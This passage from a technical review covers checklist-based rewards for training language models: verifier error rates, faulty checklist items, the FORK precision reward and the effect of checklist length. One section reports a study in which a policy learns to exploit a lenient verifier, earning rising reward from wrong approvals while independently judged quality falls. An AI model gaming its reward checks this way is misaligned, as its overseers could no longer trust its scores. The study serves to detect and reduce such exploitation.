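The best version gained 3.13 points, or about 17 prompts, whereas training with the separate GPT-OSS verifiers had gained 8.5 and 10.1 points by step 200. Successive rows differ by only about four prompts each, too few to establish how much any single remedy contributes. The runs were also only a quarter as long as the one that fell to 55.1, so it is unclear whether the remedies prevent the collapse or only delay it. Because the remedies rely on labelled examples, this form of self-verification still needs correct verdicts from outside the model.

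### Following false approvals through training

A separate verifier cannot drift in this way, but a policy can still learn what the verifier overlooks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked this process by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. The reward was the weighted share of items the verifier approved. Each domain had one run with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and one with GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used as a judge.

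A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the policies' responses on the same items but had no influence on training. The researchers first compared several possible verifiers' verdicts on the untrained policy's responses with the panel's majority verdicts. The table gives percentages of all item verdicts.

| Verifier | False approvals, medicine | False rejections, medicine | False approvals, science | False rejections, science |
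|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

These figures are shares of all items, including satisfied ones, so the share of failed items that a verifier approves is higher. If about 70% of the medical items were failures, as the untrained policy's low scores suggest, GPT-4o-mini approved about 15% of those failures. Its specificity would then be about 0.85, better than the 0.72 that Dash and colleagues measured for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler constraints.

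Nevertheless, the policy learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini. The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose almost to the end of training in both domains, while the reward computed from the panel's verdicts stopped improving. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. Part of the gain was therefore real, but the later increases in training reward did not carry over to the panel's reward. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close together.

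To see what the policy was learning, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the items that the verifier had newly approved since the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

| Verifier in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

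This measure could rise without exploitation, because real improvements become rarer as a policy levels off while chance errors continue. But the researchers also found that the policy received more wrong approvals as training continued. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong new approvals in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

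Scores also declined on HealthBench, which has its own items and a different judge, GPT-4.1. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. The policy trained with the weaker verifier still scored clearly higher than before training, and the damage was much milder than the collapses from "python" or "Thought Process:".

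The panel is not a perfect reference. The researchers compared all these models' verdicts with pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, using an F1 score where 100 means full agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both domains, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this test, the panel is no better than the stronger training verifier. But the labelled responses came from older models, so the comparison can't show how well any of the judges handle responses shaped by training.

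### How the verifiers went wrong

GPT-5.4 wrote a short diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrong approvals in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted them into types. In 36.0% of cases, the item had several parts and the verifier accepted a response that met only some of them, such as a list that was too short. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the response only implied. In the remaining 29.4%, the response mentioned the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point.

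When a verifier wrongly approves an item that has several parts, it adds to the partial credit that averaging already gives. Suppose a response satisfies seven of eight items and only part of the eighth. Averaging gives it credit for the seven, and the verifier then gives it full credit for the eighth. Accurate verdicts would remove the credit for the eighth item, but the response would still be rewarded for the other seven.

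GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have found more opportunities to trigger errors the verifier was already making, rather than a single phrase that wins approval. Because the same kinds of leniency appear across many prompts, they are easier to exploit than the isolated programming mistakes in Zhang's study.

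Using three strong judges to monitor every training run is expensive, so the researchers also tested a measure that needs no judge. They had the policy write ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the checklist in its context, then measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the checklist. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the requirements without being given them.

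In all four runs, the measure closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the measure stopped improving midway through training, but the training reward did not show this. Stopping training at the measure's best value would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward across the three policy sizes in medicine, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The practical gain is small in these runs because the panel's reward declined only slightly after its peak.

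The same test suggests how much room the model still had to improve after training. When the untrained policy could see the checklist, its responses earned a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. Without the checklist, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never exceeded 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. The model could already satisfy many of the items when it saw them, but it had not learned to anticipate them.

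### A strong verifier with an incomplete checklist

Better verdicts do not help with failures that no checklist item covers. The researchers had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the checklist, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without it.

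The judges also rated the answers without the checklist, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The balance of items in the checklists is a likely reason. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content items satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers describe the link to checklist balance as a correlation because they did not train on checklists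 with a different balance.

A stronger verifier still reduced the harm. In one judge's ratings, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the overall loss from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

Some of the preference for the untrained policy may come from the instructions for judging without a checklist, which told the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The medical policy's overall rating also fell less on HealthBench's prompts, by only 0.24 points. Each set-up had a single training run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but all three judges agreed that the trained policy's answers were more complete, less accurate and worse overall.

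## What makes a checklist item useful or harmful

A verifier can judge every item correctly and still produce the wrong reward if the items don't match the request. Dash and colleagues list four common faults in generated checklists: a missing requirement, an unnecessary one, two requirements in one item, and one requirement split into several. A fifth fault, vague wording, makes the verdicts less informative.

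### Five faults in the Paris checklist

The good list for the Paris prompt has three items: exactly three bullets, every bullet about Paris, and no use of the word "travel". The table shows what four responses earn under this list and under four faulty versions of it, assuming every verdict is right. The complete response is correct but dull. The Métro response is lively but uses "travel". The two responses about Rome are dull and avoid the word.

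| List | Complete | Métro, with "travel" | Three bullets on Rome | Four bullets on Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good list | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Item on "travel" missing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| "Is the response engaging?" added | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Number and topic in one item | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Topic split into one item per bullet | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

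When the checklist has no item on "travel", the Métro response earns the full reward. Training then does not discourage the policy from using the word, and a more accurate verifier would not help.

The unnecessary item lowers the complete response's reward by a quarter, which ties it with the Métro response. Under the good list, the four responses would get GRPO advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With the extra item, the complete response and the Métro response both get +0.90, so training reinforces liveliness as much as following the instructions. An unnecessary item does no harm in GRPO when all the responses in a group satisfy it or all fail it, because it then shifts and rescales every reward equally.

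Merging number and topic into one item removes a distinction. The response with four bullets on Rome fails both requirements but earns the same score as the one with three bullets, which fails only one, so the policy gains nothing from fixing the number alone. Merging also has an advantage, since the Métro response now earns 0.50 instead of 0.67, much as it would if the trainer had grouped the two items. But that holds only if the verifier requires both halves, and accepting a partly satisfied item was the most common kind of wrong approval in the medical and science runs described earlier. Dash and colleagues' example of a merged item is also weak because it requires only that the response mention Paris and use three bullets, so a three-bullet list about Rome that mentions Paris once would satisfy it.

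Splitting the topic item raises its weight from one third to three fifths and can reverse a ranking. Under the good list, an answer with four bullets on Paris, one of them containing "travel", earns 0.33, and an answer with three bullets on Rome earns 0.67. After the split, the Paris answer earns 0.60 and the Rome answer earns 0.40. The extra weight comes from how the writer happened to divide the request, though the topic may deserve it. Duplicate items distort the weights in the same way.

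To see the effect of vague wording, suppose the third item becomes "Does the response respect the restriction on travel?" The grader might reject a harmless bullet about train stations in one verdict and approve the Métro bullet in another because it isn't travel advice. If sensitivity and specificity on this item both fall to 0.55, its informativeness α′ is 0.10. With GPT-OSS-20B's error rates on the other two items, the difference in mean reward between the complete response and the Métro response shrinks from 0.197 to 0.033, and the separation falls from 0.68 to 0.10. Detecting the difference then takes about 43 times as many comparisons.

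For the earlier example of stent checkups, Fan and Yoon contrast two wordings of an item. One says that a response "considers the patient's location", which a remark about regional differences can seem to satisfy. The other says that it "asks for" the location. Their training method, MetaRubric, rewrites ambiguous items between stages. It accepts a new version only if the verdicts on held-out responses agree better with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed. Physicians wrote the original items in HealthBench, and MetaRubric changed the wording or an accompanying label of 45.2% of 10,448 items.

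It is less clear that the new wording improves training by itself. When Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B from the start on the final lists, it scored only 9.04 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model, 10.56 for ordinary GRPO on a fixed list, and 13.02 for the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they match the errors the policy is making at the time. Each figure comes from a single run.

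### Changing the list and keeping the verifier

To measure how much the checklist matters, Dash and colleagues trained policies on checklists from three sources: the untrained policy itself, DeepSeek-R1, and the true constraints stored with each prompt. They repeated this with both GPT-OSS verifiers and compared IFEval scores at step 200.

| Source of the list | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
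| Untrained policy | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| True constraints | 85.90 | 86.58 |

The score was 73.89 before training and reached 87.20 with the exact rule checker. The best list raised the score by 10.8 points more than the worst with the smaller verifier, and by 5.6 more with the larger one. Using the larger verifier instead of the smaller one added 5.9 points with the policy's own lists, 1.6 with DeepSeek-R1's and 0.7 with the true constraints.

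The list therefore had the larger effect, but the comparison is uneven. The lists range from a small model's drafts to the ground truth, whereas the two verifiers have nearly the same item error rates. A fairer comparison gives the same weak model, the untrained policy, each job in turn. With DeepSeek-R1's lists and GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, the score was 82.41. It dropped by a similar amount in both cases, to 75.07 when the untrained policy wrote the lists and to 73.83 when it judged the responses.

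The choice of verifier also mattered less when the list was good, and a good verifier partly made up for a poor list. This may be because the verifier sees the original instruction along with each item, so a stronger model can work out what a badly worded item was supposed to mean. Dash and colleagues do not report which faults the policy's lists contained, so this explanation is a guess.

Most of the remaining loss comes from imperfect lists. With GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1's lists, the policy finished 4.8 points below the exact checker. Replacing those lists with the true constraints recovered 3.5 points. The other 1.3 come from the verifier's errors, a small loss given that it approves 28% of failed constraints.

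However, IFEval tests the same kind of requirements as the true constraints and ignores content, which DeepSeek-R1's lists can legitimately include. The 3.5-point difference therefore probably overstates how faulty the generated lists are. The smaller differences are also uncertain, since 0.7 points is about four prompts if the score counts whole prompts.

### Requirements that the task never stated

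Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, isolated one checklist fault, the unnecessary requirement. They invented twelve cloud-computing environments with known security weaknesses and prepared 72 short reports on them, 24 correct and 48 with a single flaw each, such as a missed or fabricated weakness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged each report against a checklist, and a report passed only if it satisfied every item.

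A list of six hand-written items per environment passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while a list of twelve items that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote passed 4.2%. Both lists rejected every flawed report, so the second list's extra strictness did not help. Nearly every generated item that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as recommending that anonymous access be disabled when the task was only to report weaknesses.

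Changing the judge made little difference. With three Claude models as judges, 95.8% to 100% of correct reports passed the hand-written list and 0% to 4.2% passed the generated one. All three models are capable judges from one family, so this result is consistent with the large verifier effect that Dash and colleagues found with Command R7B.

Some checklist items are useful, though. When Sonnet judged reports without a checklist, it passed every correct report but also every report that had missed a weakness, because its instructions included nothing about completeness.

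The hand-written items also had an advantage because the person who wrote them knew which weaknesses the environments were built around. Asgari and colleagues then added one more real weakness to each environment, which made twelve formerly correct reports incomplete. The hand-written list caught none of them because it was missing a requirement, the opposite of the generated list's fault.

If training averages the verdicts, an unnecessary item would lower a correct report's reward only by that item's share. But on a twelve-item list, a correct report without the unrequested recommendation would earn 11/12, the same as a report that includes it but misses a weakness covered by one item. As with the engaging Métro response, the policy could make up for a real failure by adding something nobody requested.

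The fault also appears outside invented data. On RAGTruth, a collection of responses that people have checked for unsupported claims, a checklist of ten general items passed only 41.2% of the faithful responses, while a verdict without a checklist passed 80.6%. Depending on the run, 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed an item that forbade inferences beyond what the source directly supports. Combining several passages into an answer requires some inference, and the human annotators had accepted such inferences.

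### Finding the responsible items

When several items reject the same report, a simple count of rejections exaggerates how much each item matters. Asgari and colleagues divide every rejection equally among the items that caused it. If two items reject a flawed report, each gets half a point of credit, and if two items reject a correct report, each gets half a point of blame. They prove that this is the exact Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among the players. The method applies to lists where every item must pass, since in an average each failed item already lowers the score separately.

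The hand-written items had 60 points of credit and one of blame on an extended set of 108 reports. A second generated list rejected 34 of the 36 correct reports, so it had 34 points of blame.

An item is most valuable if it alone catches some flawed report. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models review and revise the checklists for several rounds, without labelled examples. The models deleted 186 items, of which 78 had each been the only item to catch some flawed report, and only two had any blame for failing correct reports. The models also added requirements. After four rounds of unrestricted review by Opus, the share of correct reports that the hand-written list passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another.

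Labelled examples worked much better. Opus revised the second generated list once, after seeing 36 reports with pass or fail labels and the judge's verdicts. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to between 80.6% and 83.3%. The revised list also gained a broad item checking whether the report mentions every other real weakness, and the list caught all twelve reports with the unexpected omission. In later rounds without labels, Opus deleted this item in nearly every environment, once calling it "the vague completeness check". The share of those omissions caught then fell to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other.

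Broad wording can therefore be useful. This item worked because the judge had a complete inventory of each environment to compare with the report. Without such a reference, the judge would have to guess what is missing. The samples are small, and Claude models wrote, revised and applied all the generated lists, but the largest effects are far too big to be noise.

### When a poor list is worse than none

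In the training runs by Dash and colleagues, even the policy's own lists raised the score, by 1.2 points with the smaller verifier and 7.1 with the larger one. But Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found in *C2* that a poor list can make a judge less accurate than no list at all. They tested two models of about eight billion parameters, each of which read two responses to a prompt and chose the better one. The pairs came from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is the more polished one, so an item that rewards polish favors the worse response.

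The models wrote five lists for each pair, and GPT-5 rated each list from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly on 300 pairs that had at least one good list (rated 4 or 5) and one poor list (rated 1 or 2).

| List given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Chosen at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Poor | 39.6 | 49.3 |

Good lists raised accuracy by 8.2 and 13.6 points, and poor ones lowered it by 10.7 and 11.7. With a poor list, Tulu3-8B did worse than chance, so it was following the list to wrong answers. Lists chosen at random made almost no difference on average.

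GPT-5 rated each list partly on how well it distinguished the better response from the worse one, so some of the gain from highly rated lists is circular. The result still shows that these judges follow the items they receive, whether or not the items are sound.

Kawabata and Sugawara used this effect to train both a list writer and a judge. For each pair with a known answer, a model wrote 16 lists, and they measured how far each list moved the model's judgment toward or away from that answer. They trained the writer to produce lists like the most helpful one, and the judge to recognise misleading lists and decide without them. On RM-Bench, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.8%. Across four benchmarks it averaged 78.5%, about the same as with lists written by the much larger Qwen3-32B (78.4%). Tulu3-8B averaged only 58.3%, against 70.4% when it used the larger model's lists, so a weak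 writer remains a limitation. The writer also sees both responses before it writes, which is not possible when a list must stay fixed throughout training.

### Drafting items from sample responses

A checklist writer can see sample responses before training starts, even if it can't see the policy's later ones. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares two ways of writing a checklist. In the direct method, a large model reads the prompt and extracts the requirements. In the other, the large model also sees responses of varying quality from four smaller models and lists all the ways a response could fail.

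The researchers wanted each list to be comprehensive, with few requirements missing, and natural, with only requirements that follow from the prompt. They wanted each item to be atomic, covering one requirement, and objective, leaving little room for interpretation. These four properties correspond closely to the faults above.

The researchers rated lists for 50 prompts by hand. Drafting lists from sample responses raised the scores for atomic items from 68 to 90 and for comprehensiveness from 74 to 82, while naturalness fell by one point. GPT-4o rated lists for all 500 prompts and also preferred those drafted from responses, but it scored them lower on comprehensiveness (64.8 compared with 69.2). The evidence that sample responses uncover missing requirements is therefore mixed.

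The trained models give a clearer comparison, although they learned from ranked pairs and not from the scores themselves.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval, average | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Lists drafted from the prompt alone | 76.9 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| Lists drafted from sample responses | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Lists drafted from sample responses did better than lists drafted from the prompt alone on two benchmarks and equally well on the third. The prompt-only lists lowered IFEval's strict prompt-level score from 72.5 to 69.5, while the response-based lists left it almost unchanged at 72.6. The researchers suggest that a list drawn only from the prompt gives an already trained model little new information.

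A writer can also look for requirements outside the prompt and the responses. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, had a model search for facts and common mistakes before it wrote each list. The items can then include specific prohibitions, such as one against stating a wrong running time for a standard algorithm. The method also limits the number of items to keep out redundant ones.

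Mei and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with lists from different sources. With GPT-5's lists, it scored 73.7 on ResearchQA, higher than all the other 8-billion-parameter models they compared. When the model researched and wrote its own lists, it did better on expert reasoning tests than with GPT-5's lists, but worse on research tasks. So a policy's own lists are not always as poor as those in Dash and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies differ in model, task and drafting method.

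### Why lists seldom name what to avoid

A prompt usually states what the user wants, and a reference answer shows what a good response contains, so a writer can turn either into a short list of things to include. Neither mentions most of the unlimited possible mistakes. The Paris list has an item on "travel" only because the user forbade the word. It has no item on a false opening date for the Louvre or an unrequested paragraph about hotels. Even the drafting method based on sample responses favours things to include, because it defines a requirement as something whose absence makes a response fail.

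In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting reward as a measure of recall (the weighted share of the listed content that a response covers), not precision (the share of the response that is worth having). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical prompts as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, about nine in ten of whose checklist items name something to include, and found a similar pattern. The share of these items that responses satisfied rose from 20.3% to 35.3%, while the share for items about things to avoid fell from 40.4% to 37.2%.

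Their alternative reward, FORK, adds precision to recall. A language model first divides the response into units of about one sentence. It then decides which items each unit helps to satisfy. Every item has one point of credit, which it shares equally among its units, so three sentences that repeat the same advice get a third of a point each for that item. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for the response. Precision P is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. With R for recall, the reward is:

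F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a higher β gives recall more weight. Suppose a list has eight equally weighted items. One response has eight sentences, of which six are correct and satisfy one item each, so its precision, recall and reward are all 0.75. A second response adds twelve sentences, only one of which satisfies another item. Its recall rises to 0.875, but its precision falls to 7/20, or 0.35, and its reward is 0.50. An ordinary average of the item scores would rank the second response higher.

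The table compares trained policies on medical prompts. GPT-5.4 judged recall and precision. It also chose between each policy's responses and the untrained model's without seeing the list.

| Reward in training | Recall | Precision | Average length | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Weighted average | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
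| Two general items added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Higher weights for things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| New items added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| One overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two general items required every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They address the right faults but changed little, probably because a response that fails both can make up the score on other items. FORK makes this kind of compensation harder because low precision limits the reward however high the recall is. When Ryu and colleagues averaged precision and recall instead, the policy made up for low recall with high precision, and its recall fell to 26.2.

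With β = 1.25, FORK matched the weighted average's recall (35.8) and still had a precision of 49.0. The share of satisfied items about things to avoid rose to 42.9%, above the untrained model's 40.4%. The trade-off was less favourable on ResearchQA, where recall was 58.9 with FORK and 64.4 with the weighted average. However, GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's responses to the untrained model's more often (67.1% compared with 16.1%).

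The preference figures depend on the judge's instructions. These were the same as in the earlier study of medical and science checklists, where judges were told to pay special attention to false claims. With different instructions, the policy trained with β = 1 won even more often, in 84.8% of comparisons. The training judge's decisions on necessity are a bigger concern, because they correlated only moderately (0.53) with those of three stronger models.

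FORK still depends on the checklist, because a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to satisfy an item. If the checklist lacks a requirement, an ordinary average gives no reward for a sentence that meets it, but FORK can count that sentence as unnecessary and lower the reward. The policy may then learn to leave out something the user needs.

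## Why longer checklists stop helping

Adding items is the simplest way to guard against a missing requirement, and it also seems to make the reward less noisy. If the verifier's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average over K items is proportional to 1/K. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, the reward for a complete response has a standard deviation of 0.33 with one item, 0.12 with eight and 0.06 with thirty.

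A steadier reward is useful only if it still distinguishes complete responses from incomplete ones. A longer list does not remove the reward's bias or the errors that several items share, and it makes each item a smaller part of the reward.

### Bias on a longer list

For a near miss, the bias grows as the list gets longer. A response that fails one item satisfies 67% of a three-item list but 97% of a thirty-item list. The table splits the expected squared error of the checklist reward into its parts, using GPT-OSS-20B's error rates. Dash and colleagues do not report the table's figures, which follow from their formulas and measured rates.

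| Items (K) | Complete response, total error | Near miss, squared bias | Near miss, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.639 | 0.015 |
| 30 | 0.020 | 0.728 | 0.004 |

Lengthening the checklist from three items to thirty removes almost all of the variance on a near miss, but total error rises from 0.505 to 0.732. GPT-OSS-20B's overall verdict has an error of 0.338 on incomplete responses, whatever the length of the checklist.

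Dash and colleagues also work out how long a list must be for its error to be no larger than that of the overall verdict. On an incomplete response that meets their condition on bias, where the checklist's average reward is no higher than the overall verdict's, this length is enough:

K ≥ 1 / (4q(1 − q))

At the overall specificity q of either GPT-OSS verifier, two items are enough. The threshold rises to 6 items if q is 0.95 and to 26 if q is 0.99, because a verdict that reliable has little variance for a checklist to reduce.

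But the condition on bias, as calculated earlier, holds only when a response satisfies at most 9.3% of the items with GPT-OSS-20B, or 0.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. So the two-item threshold applies only to responses that fail nearly every item.

On a complete response, the corresponding threshold is:

K ≥ p′(1 − p′) / ((1 − p) − (1 − p′)²)

With the GPT-OSS error rates, a single item is enough for the checklist to match the overall verdict. The formula matters for a verifier whose sensitivity is lower on single items (p′) than on whole responses (p). If p′ is 0.80 and p is 0.95, the checklist needs 16 items to match the overall verdict's error. If p is 0.97, no checklist is long enough, because the checklist's squared bias (0.04) is larger than the overall verdict's total error (0.03).

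No checklist length helps on incomplete responses, either, once they satisfy more than about 51% of items with GPT-OSS-20B or 44% with GPT-OSS-120B, the limits given earlier. Length matters only in a narrow band below these limits. For example, a GPT-OSS-20B checklist would need about 40 items to match the overall verdict on a response that satisfies exactly half of them. Dash and colleagues conclude that no condition on length alone can guarantee an improvement.

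Squared error exaggerates the harm to GRPO training, because GRPO cancels any offset common to all responses. Whether a longer checklist helps training depends more on how it changes the differences between responses' scores.

### Errors that items share

The variance falls as 1/K only if the errors are independent. The general formula in Dash and colleagues' proof adds a covariance for every pair of items, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of K. If all verdicts have the same variance and every two errors have the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

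Variance of the average = (variance of one verdict) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the list grows, so a list of K correlated items reduces noise only as much as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent items would. With a correlation of 0.2, eight items are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, thirty are equivalent to about 4.4, and no list can be equivalent to more than five.

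The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, because Dash and colleagues did not measure it. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay scoring, found an average correlation of 0.26, which would limit any list to the equivalent of 3.8 independent items. Its lowest and highest values, 0.15 and 0.49, would give limits of 6.7 and 2.0.

Results from essay scoring may not apply well to checklists of simple constraints. A verifier that miscounts bullet points can still find a forbidden word, so its errors on those two items may be largely unrelated. It is more likely to make related errors on several items about the quality of the same medical recommendation.

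### One failed item among many

A complete response and a near miss both satisfy the same K − 1 items, and on those items only chance makes their verdicts differ. The remaining item is the only one that distinguishes them. The verifier is more likely to approve it in the complete response, by α′, and it counts for 1/K of the average:

Difference in mean reward = α′ / K

The noise comes from all the items. A verdict on a satisfied item has a variance of p′(1 − p′), and a verdict on a failed item has a variance of q′(1 − q′). The complete response has K verdicts of the first kind. The near miss has K − 1 of the first kind and one of the second. Adding these variances and dividing by K² gives the variance of the difference between the two rewards. In the separation, the factor K then cancels:

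Separation = α′ / √((2K − 1) × p′(1 − p′) + q′(1 − q′))

Adding items to the list leaves the numerator unchanged but adds noise to the denominator, so for long lists the separation falls roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of items. Averaging over more items reduces the noise in each reward, but it shrinks the difference between the rewards faster.

This is again arithmetic from the measured error rates, not a result that Dash and colleagues report:

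| Items (K) | Difference in mean reward, 20B | Separation, 20B | Separation, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.074 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.066 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 0.039 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.020 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Overall verdict | 0.139 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Detecting the difference takes about nine times as many comparisons with thirty items as with three. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise by the same factor as the difference.

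With GPT-OSS-20B, the checklist separates the two responses better than the overall verdict until the list reaches about 38 items. With GPT-OSS-120B, its advantage disappears between eight and nine items. Most of the lists in Dash and colleagues' training runs had five to eight items, just short of that point, which fits the near tie between the two policies trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

These crossing points depend on two assumptions, both of which probably fail and shift the points in opposite directions. One is that errors are independent. If errors on items for the same response have a correlation of 0.2, but errors on different responses remain independent, the separation with GPT-OSS-20B drops to 0.28 at eight items and 0.09 at thirty. The checklist then falls behind the overall verdict at about 12 items with GPT-OSS-20B and at five with GPT-OSS-120B.

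The other assumption is that the overall verdict is no worse on near misses than on other failures. A verifier judging a response against thirty requirements could easily overlook a single failure. If GPT-OSS-120B approved 40% of near misses instead of 29%, its overall verdict would not match the checklist until the list had about 28 items.

### When extra items do separate responses

A near miss is the hardest case for a long checklist, because both responses satisfy every added item. Length helps when the added items reveal further differences. For example, if the weaker response fails a quarter of the items at every length, the difference in mean reward with GPT-OSS-20B stays at 0.15 while the noise falls, so the separation rises from 0.60 on four items to 1.19 on sixteen.

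The best checklist length may change during training. A weak policy fails many requirements, and different responses fail different ones, so a long list can rank the responses well. Later, every response in a group may satisfy most of the items. In GRPO, these items do no harm if the verifier is accurate, but if it is noisy, each one adds random differences between the scores of responses that all satisfy it.

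Contradictory items also cancel out. If one item requires full detail and another requires brevity, a detailed answer and a brief answer each satisfy one of them. With equal weights and equal error rates, the pair contributes nothing to the expected difference between the two answers' scores, but it still adds noise.

### Training with one to nine items

In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of checklist items in training. They trained a search agent to answer questions by combining facts from several texts. At each step, the agent either searches for a passage or submits an answer. A second model writes K items for that specific action, scores each one between −1 and 1, and averages the scores into a reward for the step.

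Unlike the checklists described so far, the items in this set-up judge a single action instead of a finished response, and the model that writes and scores them keeps learning during training. It is trained to make the step rewards add up to 1 when the final answer is right and to 0 when it is wrong.

Tian and colleagues compared checklist lengths by annotating the same example runs with one, three, five, seven or nine items per action. They then repeated the rest of the training with Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two linked facts. Exact match is the share of answers that match the reference, and F1 also gives credit when only some of the words match.

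| Items per action | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.00 | 53.52 |
| 3 | 42.80 | 55.07 |
| 5 | 41.40 | 54.30 |
| 7 | 40.60 | 53.63 |
| 9 | 42.40 | 55.15 |

Three items gave the best exact match, but the evidence for a peak is weak. The best and worst checklist lengths differed by 11 of the 500 evaluation questions, and three items beat nine by two. A single score in this range has a standard error of about 2.2 points, as large as the whole spread. Tian and colleagues mention no repeated runs for this comparison, and they chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same questions. The experiment provides no evidence that more items keep helping, but it cannot identify the best number.

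The longer lists were repetitive. Tian and colleagues grouped the items for each action by meaning and found that nine items covered only about three themes on average. Exact copies were rare, and most of the repetition came from paraphrases. In one example, all seven items were rewordings of the same question.

This repetition limits what a longer list can add, but it may not do much harm. Tian and colleagues suggest that the model uses paraphrases to give important themes more weight, and the scores within a theme differed only modestly. The nine-item lists came second in exact match and first in F1, so duplicates were probably not the main reason for the lower scores at five and seven items.

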